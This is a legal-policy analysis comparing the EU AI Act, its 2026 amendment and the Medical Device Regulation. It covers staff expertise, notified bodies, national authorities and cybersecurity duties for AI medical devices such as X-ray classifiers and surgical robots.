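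The final Act turned the recital into a duty. Article 26(2), as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The legislators also slightly relaxed the requirement on providers, who must now enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That is more realistic, since even the developers of a large neural network don't fully understand it.

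Article 26(2) doesn't define "necessary competence" or mention attacks. For a model that reads chest X-rays, a hospital would probably choose an experienced radiologist, who can recognise a wrong reading whatever caused it. If the model labels three obviously diseased lungs healthy in one morning, a radiologist who has never heard of hidden instructions will correct the three reports and carry on. A colleague who knows about them may notice that all three images arrived on discs from the same outside clinic, and call the IT department. Learning about such attacks probably takes an hour or two of extra training.

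The hospital's other duties depend on that kind of suspicion. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately. If nobody suspects an attack, the hospital may treat the readings as ordinary mistakes and report nothing.

The word "authority" could matter most in the operating theatre, where a nurse or technician may be the first to see a robotic arm move strangely. Their training is of little use if only the surgeon is allowed to interrupt the operation.

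The MDR has no equivalent duty for hospitals, because it deals mainly with the companies that make and sell devices. MDR Annex I requires manufacturers to consider the knowledge and training of the intended users, to offer training where appropriate, and to state in the instructions any special training or qualifications users need. A manufacturer could therefore state that operators of its robot must know how to respond to a suspected break-in. Whether the hospital has to comply depends largely on national healthcare rules. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that these rules always apply to surgical robots alongside EU law.

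Article 26(2) won't apply to AI medical devices until 2 August 2028, so there is no record of how hospitals comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, says that teams preparing for the duty "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough". The article is about small businesses and this passage gives no figures, so the claim is only an informed impression. It is plausible, though, because a company can quickly draw up a chart showing who has authority, whereas competence takes longer to acquire and is harder to document.

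### AI literacy before and after the amendment

Article 4 of the 2024 Act also introduced a duty on AI literacy, which has no counterpart in the 2021 draft or the MDR. AI literacy means roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The duty covers every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Until Article 26(2) takes effect, it will be the Act's main rule on the knowledge of hospital staff who work with AI devices.

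Originally, companies had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

In recital 8, the European Parliament and the Council explain the change. Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and there was evidence that it burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission and the member states now have to help, for example by offering training. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, must recommend common objectives.

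The change is smaller than it may sound, because the old duty already required only a hospital's "best extent", and a hospital that does nothing would break either rule. The new rule no longer sets a target for what staff know. An inspector could once ask whether the staff knew enough, but can now ask only whether the hospital took measures that suit the staff and the system. A single online course might meet that requirement even if the staff soon forgot its content.

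There is a good argument for the softer rule, because Article 4 also covers a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot. Strict training duties make more sense for people who oversee high-risk systems, and Article 26(2) provides for such duties. The argument is weaker for ordinary hospital AI software, such as a program that summarises letters, which is often not high-risk. An attacker can hide an instruction in a referral letter as easily as in a scan, and the softened Article 4 is the Act's only rule about what the staff who use such software know.

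### The person responsible for compliance

By contrast, the MDR requires every manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" (Article 15, unrelated to Article 15 of the AI Act). This person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science and at least one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. Small companies may use someone from outside the company, who must be permanently available to them.

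The compliance officer makes sure that the company checks devices before release, keeps the technical documentation up to date, monitors devices on the market and reports serious incidents. The law forbids the company from disadvantaging the officer for doing this properly.

None of the qualifications required of the officer involves computer security. A lawyer with a year in regulatory affairs qualifies, even at a company that makes surgical robots. In practice the officer would ask the engineers, but someone first has to suspect that a strange malfunction was deliberate. If nobody does, the company will report it to the authority as a technical fault.

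The AI Act has no equivalent of the MDR's person responsible for regulatory compliance. Like the 2021 draft, Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, but the Act doesn't prescribe anyone's education or experience. A provider of a high-risk system has to address data poisoning where appropriate, but can choose which staff do so. This is defensible, because the authorities can judge the product, and a company with well-qualified staff can still build a poor one. But it makes the provider's work harder to judge from outside, so the notified body's assessment matters more.

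### What a notified body's staff must know

The relevant rules are in Article 33 of the 2021 draft, Article 31 of the final Act and Annex VII of the MDR.

| Subject | 2021 draft | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI technologies, data and data computing, the high-risk requirements | Relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing, the high-risk requirements | Device law, standards, risk management, clinical evaluation, the devices under review |
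| Education | No rule | No rule | Product reviewers need a relevant degree or an equivalent qualification |
| Experience | Required, with no minimum | Required, with no minimum | Four years with healthcare products or in related work, two of them with the technology or science under review |
| Kinds of staff | Administrative, technical, scientific | The same, plus legal | Administrative, technical, scientific, clinical |
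| The body's own cybersecurity | No rule | "Suitable cybersecurity requirements" | Confidentiality rules only |

The final wording of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*, differs little from the draft. The last row of the table shows the most useful addition for security. A notified body may hold documentation from several manufacturers and have access to their models, so a thief could find several companies' secrets in one place.

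The MDR is more specific than the AI Act about the expertise of notified bodies' staff, which reverses the usual contrast between the two regulations. The MDR sets minimum years of experience, while the AI Act requires only "sufficient" staff with "experience and knowledge". The MDR also requires each body to write specific qualification criteria for certain fields, including software, functional safety and clinical evaluation, but not security. However, product reviewers must know the requirements of MDR Annex I, which include information security and protection against unauthorised access.

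The AI Act also covers attacks indirectly. Article 31 requires a notified body's staff to know the high-risk requirements, which include Article 15 and its list of attacks, from data poisoning to adversarial examples. A notified body would therefore break Article 31 if its staff had never heard of data poisoning, but might still comply if they had read about it and never tried it.

Suppose a notified body has two applicants for a job reviewing AI medical devices. One has tested medical software for ten years but has never attacked a model. The other has spent five years breaking image classifiers at a university but has never worked with a medical device. Under the MDR, the first could qualify as a product reviewer. The second probably couldn't, because the research had nothing to do with healthcare, though the body could still consult them as an outside expert. Under the AI Act, the body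 could count either applicant towards its expertise. This looser rule makes it easier to hire someone who can find a model's weaknesses, but it also allows the body to hire only the software tester and add a short course on AI.

The MDR checks more strictly whether a notified body has such staff. When a body applies for designation, a joint team takes part in the assessment, normally including one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. Under the AI Act, the national authority assesses the body alone, and the Commission and other member states may object afterwards. An authority that knows little about attacks on models could therefore approve a body that also lacks this knowledge.

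The 2026 amendment makes the reviewer's own knowledge slightly more important. The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and the amendment extends this option to slightly larger companies. A shorter file can still be good, but the reviewer has to know what to ask about anything it leaves out.

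### The new route to designation

Notified bodies for medical devices are designated under the MDR. The Digital Omnibus on AI changed how they get permission to assess AI as well.

A medical device notified body can now, in principle, submit a single application for both laws and go through one assessment. A body with designations under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council mention the MDR as an example of a law to which this could apply. However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for one, and the MDR, which is seven years older than the AI Act, contains no joint procedure. Medical device bodies therefore probably need a further change to the MDR before they can use the single application.

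Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a body already designated under the MDR could assess the AI in a device without a separate AI Act designation if the authority had checked its independence and competence during the MDR procedure. The amendment lets existing bodies keep this power on the same condition, but requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, 18 months after the amendment took effect.

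The condition is awkward because it treats a body's existing notification as proof of AI competence. An authority that approved a body in 2020 can't have examined its knowledge of the AI Act's requirements, since the Act didn't exist then. If authorities accept the old approval as proof, the body may start to assess AI before anyone has checked whether it employs suitable people. If they don't, the power to assess AI under an existing notification is of little use. The condition also omits the paragraph on the body's own cybersecurity.

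Recital 18 and Article 43(3) differ on how long the power lasts. Under the recital, it lasts for 18 months from the amendment's entry into force, so it would end in January 2028. The high-risk rules for AI medical devices start on 2 August 2028, so the power would expire six months before any manufacturer had to rely on it. Under Article 43(3), January 2028 is only the deadline for applying, and the power has no end date. An article takes precedence over a recital, so a body that applies in time can probably continue while it waits for a decision. This still leaves some uncertainty for a manufacturer that has to book an assessment for the spring of 2028.

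The third change is a list of codes in a new Annex XIV, which bodies use to specify the kinds of AI they want to assess. One set of codes refers to product laws. Another refers to the technology, and a body can combine the two:

| Example | Product code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for chest X-rays | AIP 0111 (the MDR) | AIH 0204, images and video |
| A program that reads heart recordings | AIP 0111 | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
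| A vision-language model that advises surgeons | AIP 0111 | AIH 0301, generative AI |

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, come under AIH 0401, a code for emerging technologies that the other codes don't cover. The Commission can add codes by delegated act. The MDR's list of codes dates from 2017 and covers software without specifically mentioning AI.

The technology codes should help somewhat with attacks, because changing an image by a few grey levels takes different skills from hiding an instruction in a text. But the codes sort systems by data and technique, and none concerns security. An authority might grant the code for images to a body whose staff measure accuracy well but have never tried to fool a classifier. Article 31 gives the authority grounds to refuse, but the authority would have to ask about this experience first.

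### Whether the bodies will be ready

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that there is enough time for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies then to assess devices. In a statement written while the codes were still a proposal, it warned that its members might need an entirely new designation under the AI Act. It expected the designation procedures to start only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027, which would leave less than two years for both steps.

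Notified bodies largely have to be designated before they can assess devices. If procedures opened in February 2027 and each designation took a year, the bodies would have about six months to assess every AI device that needed a certificate by August 2028. The lack of harmonised standards would slow them further, because reviewers who can't check a device against a standard have to evaluate the manufacturer's own solution. Team-NB complains that almost two years for setting up designation procedures passed "largely unused", and predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices.

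Team-NB has an interest in easier designation for its members. Its forecast also doesn't fully account for the transitional power, which could let existing bodies begin earlier if authorities interpret it generously. But the bodies know best how long designation takes, and the MDR ran into a similar problem. In 2023 the EU extended the MDR's deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, through Regulation (EU) 2023/607, partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify them all in time.

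A shortage would probably affect security testing more than most other parts of the assessment. A notified body with a long queue can't easily skip the clinical evaluation, which has its own rules and specialists, but it can much more easily accept a manufacturer's statement that the model withstood a standard attack without asking whether a better attack would have succeeded.

### Expertise in the authorities

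Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja praised the 2021 draft for requiring regulators and their staff to have certain qualities, and said they couldn't find the same requirements in the MDR. The MDR's wording only partly supports this contrast.

Article 101 of the MDR requires member states to give their competent authorities the "powers, resources, equipment and knowledge" they need to do their work properly. Article 35 goes further for the authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, which must have enough competent staff permanently available. But "knowledge" is so broad a term that a member state could staff its authority with pharmacists and mechanical engineers and reasonably argue that they had the necessary knowledge. The paper is correct that Article 101 contains nothing about specialists who can judge a device's security.

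Article 59(4) of the 2021 draft was more specific. It required authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and data computing, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of standards and legal requirements. The list didn't include cybersecurity, so the draft didn't explicitly require security specialists either, although it was supposed to remedy the MDR's lack of them. Still, someone with a deep understanding of AI technologies should know that attackers can fool them.

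Article 70(3) of the final Act, quoted in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, filled this gap by adding cybersecurity and the protection of personal data to the draft's list of what staff must know. Authorities must also protect their own systems adequately. The claim about expert staff therefore fits the 2024 law better than the draft the paper relied on.

The new list also partly makes up for a gap in the MDR. By default, the authority that supervises devices under the MDR also supervises the AI in them under the AI Act, although a member state may choose a different one. An authority that does both jobs must have cybersecurity expertise, and its specialists can also examine a surgical robot without AI. If the member state gives the AI work to another authority, the MDR authority's expertise may stay the same.

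The people who vet the notified bodies also need expertise. The draft required only a sufficient number of competent staff. Article 28(7) of the final Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, requires staff to have the expertise necessary for their function in fields such as information technology, AI and law. Cybersecurity isn't among these examples, but Article 70(3), which covers the same authorities, includes it.

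Enforcement of the staffing rules is lighter in the final Act than in the draft. The draft would have required member states to report to the Commission every year on their authorities' money and staff. The final Act requires a report every two years, although member states must still review their needs annually. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish them, so a hospital may never find out whether its national authority employs anyone who understands attacks on models.

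The largest pool of expertise may not be available for supervising medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, sole responsibility for supervising many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under Recital 29, the Office should have enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. But this arrangement excludes AI related to products covered by the laws in AI Act Annex I, including medical devices. If a large AI company built a chatbot and a surgical assistant on its own model, a national authority would supervise the surgical assistant, while the AI Office would supervise the chatbot.

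National authorities can ask for help from the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act set up. The amendment caps the fee at the rate the Commission pays. If someone at the authority can recognise when help is needed, this could be very useful to a small country that needs an expert in adversarial attacks for two weeks a year.

### Late authorities and small ones

Member states had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had not announced a choice, or had announced one but not put it into law, and the published plans tended to divide market surveillance among several authorities. That makes expertise harder to build, because each authority needs its own experts or has to borrow them.

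The situation had improved only modestly by April 2026. The *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev, 2026) lists six of the 27 member states as having completed or largely completed designation by then: Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were close. The other 18, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were still drafting laws or consulting, or had published no workable plan.

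The source is an anonymous website whose title refers to transposing the AI Act, although member states transpose directives, not regulations like the Act. Its exact count may be wrong. The general picture of delay is more reliable, because the European Parliament and the Council cite the late establishment of national authorities as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

A country can also have an authority without having much expertise. The Commission estimated in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 draft that supervision might take 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, depending on what the country already had. A single official would need an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety, and the 2024 law added cybersecurity and data protection. Even a staff of 25 would have to cover recruitment software, toys and lifts as well as surgical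 robots.

Italy has made its National Cybersecurity Agency a market surveillance authority for AI, so one of its authorities already has staff who specialise in security. The agency may know less about patients, and would have to work closely with the health authorities on medical devices. Still, teaching security specialists how a radiology department works is probably easier than turning a small product safety office into a security agency.

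### Whether a duty to have expertise produces it

Most member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming an authority, a simple duty that anyone can check. There is therefore little reason to expect prompt compliance with the duty to employ people who have an "in-depth understanding" of seven or so subjects, which an outsider can hardly verify.

The consequences of falling short also differ. A notified body can lose its designation and the work that depends on it, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act for breaching Article 31. A private hospital that assigns untrained overseers risks a fine on the same scale, while each member state decides how far to fine public hospitals. A government that underfunds its authority faces mainly a discussion in the Board. The Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, but such cases take years, and the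 dispute would be over whether four specialists were "sufficient". The incentives are therefore weakest for the authorities, the group that most concerned Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja.

The MDR's detailed criteria for notified bodies presumably kept out some unqualified reviewers, but they didn't increase the number of qualified ones, and manufacturers had to wait. The Commission's evaluation still found that the bodies applied the requirements unevenly. Attacks on models are a narrower specialism than medical software, and experts in them can earn far more at AI companies than at a public authority. Under the AI Act, providers, notified bodies and authorities in 27 countries must all look for these experts in the same few years.

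Even so, the written duty is useful, because the head of an authority can cite Article 70(3) when asking the finance ministry for a security specialist. Under Article 101 of the MDR, the ministry could reply that the authority already has the necessary knowledge. Officials can also build their knowledge gradually. By 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, every member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop and test new AI systems before selling them. Officials who watch a company attack its own device there will learn more than they would from its documentation.

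A practical test would reveal more about reviewers' competence than a list of their qualifications. An authority could give a notified body a classifier with a known weakness, for example one whose defence stops the standard attack but not a slightly better one, and see whether the reviewers find it. The 2018 experiments would provide plenty of material. Neither Article 31 of the AI Act nor Annex VII of the MDR requires such a test.

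## How both regulations apply to one medical device

Article 15 of the AI Act covers a medical device that meets two conditions. The device must be an AI system or contain one as a safety component, and the MDR must require a notified body to assess it. Some surgical robots don't meet the first condition, so only the MDR covers attacks on them. Software that analyses X-rays usually meets both conditions, so its manufacturer must comply with both regulations.

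### A surgical robot without a learned model

One example is a robot that a surgeon operates from a console. Its software scales down the surgeon's hand movements, filters out tremor and calculates how far each motor must turn for the instrument to follow. Engineers wrote all the formulas, and the robot never starts a movement by itself.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expected the AI Act to cover such a robot, and in a footnote they place all current surgical robots under Annex I(b) of the 2021 draft. That annex defined AI by listing programming techniques: machine learning under (a), logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems under (b), and statistical, search and optimisation methods under (c). The list was broad enough to make their reading plausible, but they don't explain which part of a robot uses logic- or knowledge-based techniques. Point (c) may fit better, since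 robots often use statistical methods to estimate an arm's position from noisy sensors.

The final Act has no such list, and its Annex I contains the product laws instead. Under Article 3(1), an AI system has some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The console robot turns inputs into outputs using its engineers' formulas, so it doesn't infer how to generate them. Under Recital 12, the definition should also not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The robot is therefore probably not an AI system.

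Some doubt remains, because a system can count as AI without machine learning. Chakraborty and Setty, in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), read Article 3(1) as including systems that use logic, rules or knowledge-based reasoning. The codes for notified bodies that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 partly support this reading, since AIH 0101 covers expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. A robot that searched for its own route around an artery might therefore be an AI system even without machine learning. But Chakraborty and Setty also expect an AI system to infer from data and act at least partly on its own, and the console robot hardly does either.

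If the robot is outside the AI Act, Article 15 doesn't require its manufacturer to protect it against the attacks used on the RAVEN II, which didn't depend on AI. The manufacturer still has to address them under the MDR's rules on information security and unauthorised access. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja praised the draft AI Act in a paper about robots of this kind, but the final Act probably excludes many of them.

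Adding a small AI component to a medical device can bring the device under the AI Act. In the paper's example of the hacked light bulb, the robot has an image recognition component, which today would almost certainly be a learned model. If a failure of that component could injure the patient, it is a safety component, and the AI Act applies.

The same could happen to a manufacturer that improves its security. Alemzadeh's detector predicted the effect of each command from the physics of the robot's arm. Suppose a manufacturer replaced it with a neural network trained on recordings of normal operations. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health, and the detector has that purpose. The manufacturer would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements for the detector, and it is unclear how much of the rest of the robot Article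 15 would cover. Some manufacturers may therefore prefer to keep a physics-based detector.

### X-ray software that needs a notified body

One device to which both regulations apply is a program that marks suspected tumours on chest X-rays for a radiologist. It contains a neural network that learned from earlier X-rays, so it is an AI system. It is also a medical device in its own right, because its purpose is diagnosis.

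The manufacturer first works out the device's MDR class. Rule 11 of MDR Annex VIII puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause someone's health to seriously deteriorate, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tumour can be fatal, but the manufacturer might argue for a lower class because the radiologist also looks at every image.

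For the AI Act this argument makes no difference, since all three classes need a notified body. The main guidance on combining the two laws is MDCG (2025), usually called MDCG 2025-6, which the Medical Device Coordination Group and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed in June 2025. It is not legally binding. Its classification of devices that contain AI comes down to this:

| Device with AI | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
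|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class I | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Made by a hospital for its own use | No | No |

High-risk status under the AI Act doesn't raise a device's MDR class, but a lower MDR class can end its high-risk status. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would move some software to a lower class, and any program that became ordinary class I would no longer have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act.

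If a hospital trains its own tumour detector and meets the conditions of the MDR's Article 5(5), Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply, even though the same altered X-ray could fool both the hospital's program and a commercial one. The MDCG acknowledges that such systems carry risks and promises further guidance on them.

### One risk file and one quality system

The manufacturer of the X-ray program doesn't have to do all its paperwork twice. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets it build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what it already does for the MDR. Article 9(10) does the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for the quality system. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation.

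The combined files still have to cover more than the MDR alone requires. The MDCG counts at least thirteen aspects that the AI Act requires in a quality system. A device manufacturer will already have procedures for some of them, such as risk management, but may need new ones for data governance and record-keeping. The risk file must also cover fundamental rights and biased data. If the program misses more tumours in women than in men, for example, the manufacturer has to consider discrimination as well as the missed tumours.

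In its brief guidance on attacks, the MDCG tells manufacturers to protect the training data, the trained model and the computer systems around them. It mentions data and model poisoning but not altered inputs, and it doesn't recommend a test. It explains where to file the evidence on altered X-rays, but not what evidence would be good enough.

### Recording an altered X-ray

Suppose the manufacturer considers an attack in which someone changes an X-ray by a few grey levels on its way from the scanner, so that the program misses a tumour. The combined file might look like this:

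| Entry | For the MDR | Added for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Harm: a patient's cancer treatment starts late | Vulnerability: the model errs on inputs designed to fool it |
| Measures | Check that images come from the scanner, restrict access, have a radiologist review each image | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such inputs |
| Evidence | Security tests and proof that the software works as intended | Tests of the model's own resistance |
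| Instructions for the hospital | Remaining risks and minimum IT security | The level of cybersecurity tested, and what could reduce it |
| After the sale | Reports of serious incidents | Automatic logs |

The different starting points can lead to different decisions. Suppose the program reads a million X-rays a year, of which 20,000 show a tumour. It finds 90% of the tumours and misses 2,000. In a laboratory test, it finds only 30% of the tumours when the images have been altered. The manufacturer guesses that attackers alter one X-ray in 100,000. At that rate, they would alter a scan with a tumour about once every five years and cause an extra missed tumour about once every eight. Because this is negligible next to 2,000 ordinary misses a year, the manufacturer could reasonably accept the risk under the MDR and spend its money on improving ordinary accuracy.

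But the figure of one in 100,000 is a guess. An attacker who altered 500 tumour scans at one hospital would cause about 300 extra misses.

The manufacturer must address the model's vulnerability under Article 15 of the AI Act, even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. A hospital might then learn from the test results in the instructions that the program finds only 30% of tumours on manipulated images. Instructions written for the MDR alone might only warn that such images can cause errors.

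The logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act could help an investigator tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. If the log identifies the exact file the program received, the investigator can compare that file with the original in the scanner's archive. Article 12 doesn't specifically require this level of detail for X-ray software, so the manufacturer would have to choose to record it.

The AI Act requires little additional reporting of attacks. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the serious incidents that manufacturers must report under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries under the MDR instead. If a competitor copies the model by querying it, the manufacturer probably doesn't have to report the theft under either law.

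### A single assessment

The notified body checks compliance with both laws in one procedure. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows the MDR's conformity assessment, and the high-risk requirements become part of it.

Article 43(3) also gives the reviewers some powers from Annex VII of the AI Act. They can examine the training and test data and ask for more tests. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out their own. They can also get access to the model itself, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means.

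Reviewers who never see the model may overestimate its resistance to altered images. In the 2018 experiments, the chest X-ray and skin classifiers withstood some attacks prepared on a substitute model, but none prepared on the classifiers themselves. Reviewers who know that this difference matters can avoid the mistake by asking the manufacturer to attack its own model and submit the results.

A notified body may certify a class IIa or IIb device without examining its attack tests. The MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so the notified body has to examine the technical documentation of only one representative device from each category or group before issuing a certificate. If a manufacturer sells five similar programs for different scans, the notified body might check the attack tests for only one of them.

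The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a device, a concept that the MDCG treats as separate from the MDR's own rules on changes. Retraining the device's model might therefore require a new assessment under one law but not the other. The Commission still has to explain "substantial modification" in guidelines.

If a system keeps learning after the sale, the manufacturer can describe future changes and have the notified body assess them at the start. Those changes then don't count as substantial modifications. A plan to retrain the model whenever researchers publish a new attack would let the manufacturer respond quickly. It is less clear whether this option covers a model that normally stays fixed.

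### Dates and devices already on sale

The high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year after the date set in the 2024 Act. MDCG 2025-6 predates the change and gives the old date.

Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency can be both a medical device and a high-risk use under Annex III, whose rules start on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment requires such software to follow the MDR's assessment procedure but leaves unclear whether the 2027 date or the later date for medical devices applies. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the 2027 date.

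The amendment also changed how the AI Act applies to devices already on sale. In the MDCG's reading of the 2024 Act, whether a device had to comply depended on when the manufacturer sold that individual unit, so a hospital that bought an old program after the deadline would have needed a compliant version. Under the amended Article 111(2), it depends on when the manufacturer first sold that type and model.

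If one company first sells its X-ray program in June 2028 and a rival launches a similar program that September, the rival has to comply with Article 15 immediately. The first company can still sell its program in 2032 without complying, as long as it hasn't significantly changed the design, so hospitals would have good reason to ask when a program first went on sale.

Systems intended for use by public authorities have a shorter grace period and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 111(2) doesn't specify whether public hospitals count as public authorities. If they do, old programs will have only two extra years in a large part of the European market.

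Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly bought time, and calls its changes more cosmetic than real. She objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same criticism, since a year's delay does not by itself make a model harder to fool.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

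The X-ray program has to comply with Article 15 directly because Annex I of the AI Act lists the MDR in Section A. If the MDR were in Section B, almost none of the AI Act would apply directly to the program, and the equivalent requirements would have to come from the MDR or rules made under it.

The Commission made two proposals that differed on whether the AI Act's high-risk rules should apply directly to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, presented on 19 November 2025, would have postponed those rules for devices but kept them directly applicable. Four weeks later, in its proposal to revise the MDR, the Commission proposed moving the MDR to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this as a "disruptive shift".

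Parliament went further on 26 March 2026. Amendment 44 would have abolished Section A and moved all its laws, including the MDR, to Section B, as the Portuguese institute IPN explains in *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The amendment passed by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. Gilbert, an expert it interviewed, welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits appeared.

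The Council wanted to keep both laws' requirements in force. Negotiators failed to agree on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but reached a deal in the night of 6 to 7 May. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and only machinery moved to Section B.

MedTech Europe, which represents the medical technology industry, had campaigned for the move. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that the MDR already sets rigorous requirements, and that adding the AI Act's requirements creates more work without raising standards and could delay patients' access to new technology. It wanted legislators to put the AI requirements into the MDR so that manufacturers would follow a single law.

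MedTech Europe's argument about extra work has some merit. A manufacturer has to apply two concepts of modification and follow two sets of standards, and its notified body may need a second designation. But the single file and single assessment already remove much of the duplication, and MedTech Europe gives no figures for the cost of what remains. Its claim that the AI Act doesn't set stricter requirements than the MDR is weak for attacks on models, because the MDCG writes that the MDR's requirements "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

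The case for applying the AI Act directly to medical devices appears in recital 37 of the amendment, which describes the Act as a complement that deals with risks inherent to AI. A learned model can be fooled in much the same way in a toy or a hospital scanner, so one set of rules for both makes sense. Direct application is also more certain. According to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, the Commission's proposal would add an Article 5(8) to the MDR, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopted further rules. Until it adopted those rules, the MDR would still contain no list of attacks on models, and the Commission might then leave some attacks out.

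Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, thinks the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do. In its view, the AI Act's requirements would otherwise have moved into the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and notified bodies would have carried out the same integrated assessment. This is a fair point against both sides, because if all the requirements had moved, manufacturers would have had much the same work and patients much the same protection.

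But Team-NB assumes that the transfer would have been complete, and a duty to take requirements into account doesn't guarantee that. Its statement also covers only developers. If the X-ray program were moved to Section B, the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee it. The MDR's safety and performance requirements couldn't easily replace that duty, because they apply to devices and their manufacturers. The authority supervising the program would also no longer need the cybersecurity expertise that the AI Act requires, unless it had other work under the Act.

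The dispute isn't over. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded after the May deal that the move would not happen, but the Commission has a separate proposal to revise the MDR. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, expects the question to be debated mainly during that revision, and MedTech Europe has said it will continue its campaign there.

### The power to limit AI Act duties

The May deal also offered the industry a compromise, the new Article 2(13). It lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where a law in Section A already provides an equivalent or higher level of protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". The limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

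The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the duties and the conditions. Parliament or the Council can block each act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Manufacturers must comply with both laws in full unless such an act takes effect. Under Article 2(13), the Commission "shall" adopt these acts, so it is unclear what should happen if the Commission finds no equivalent rules.

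The MDR would probably pass this test for some parts of Article 15 and fail it for others:

| Part of Article 15 | Closest rules in the MDR | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clinical evaluation, reliability and performance | Largely |
| Errors and faults | Protection against a single fault | Largely, but no specific rule on feedback loops |
| Break-ins by outsiders | Information security, protection against unauthorised access | Partly |
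| Poisoned data and altered inputs | Risk management, state of the art | Doubtful |
| Extraction of data or of the model | Information security | Doubtful |

A manufacturer could argue that the MDR also passes the test for attacks on models, because the test compares levels of protection rather than wording. It could say that the MDR's duty to develop software according to the state of the art covers new attacks as researchers publish them. It could add that copying a model harms only the model's owner, so the MDR doesn't need to match the AI Act's protection against copying.

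It could also point out that other products can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act. If a general security law is enough for those products, the MDR might seem enough for medical devices.

These arguments are not strong enough. Under Recital 19 of the amendment, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act counts only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers what Article 15 requires, so manufacturers still have to address attacks on models. The 2019 guidance on device security can't fill the gap in the MDR, because Article 2(13) concerns what the legislation itself requires. Data protection law can't make up for weak protection against the extraction of patients' data, because it isn't in Section A. Under the MDR alone, the manufacturer of the X-ray program could record altered images as a negligible risk and do nothing more about the model.

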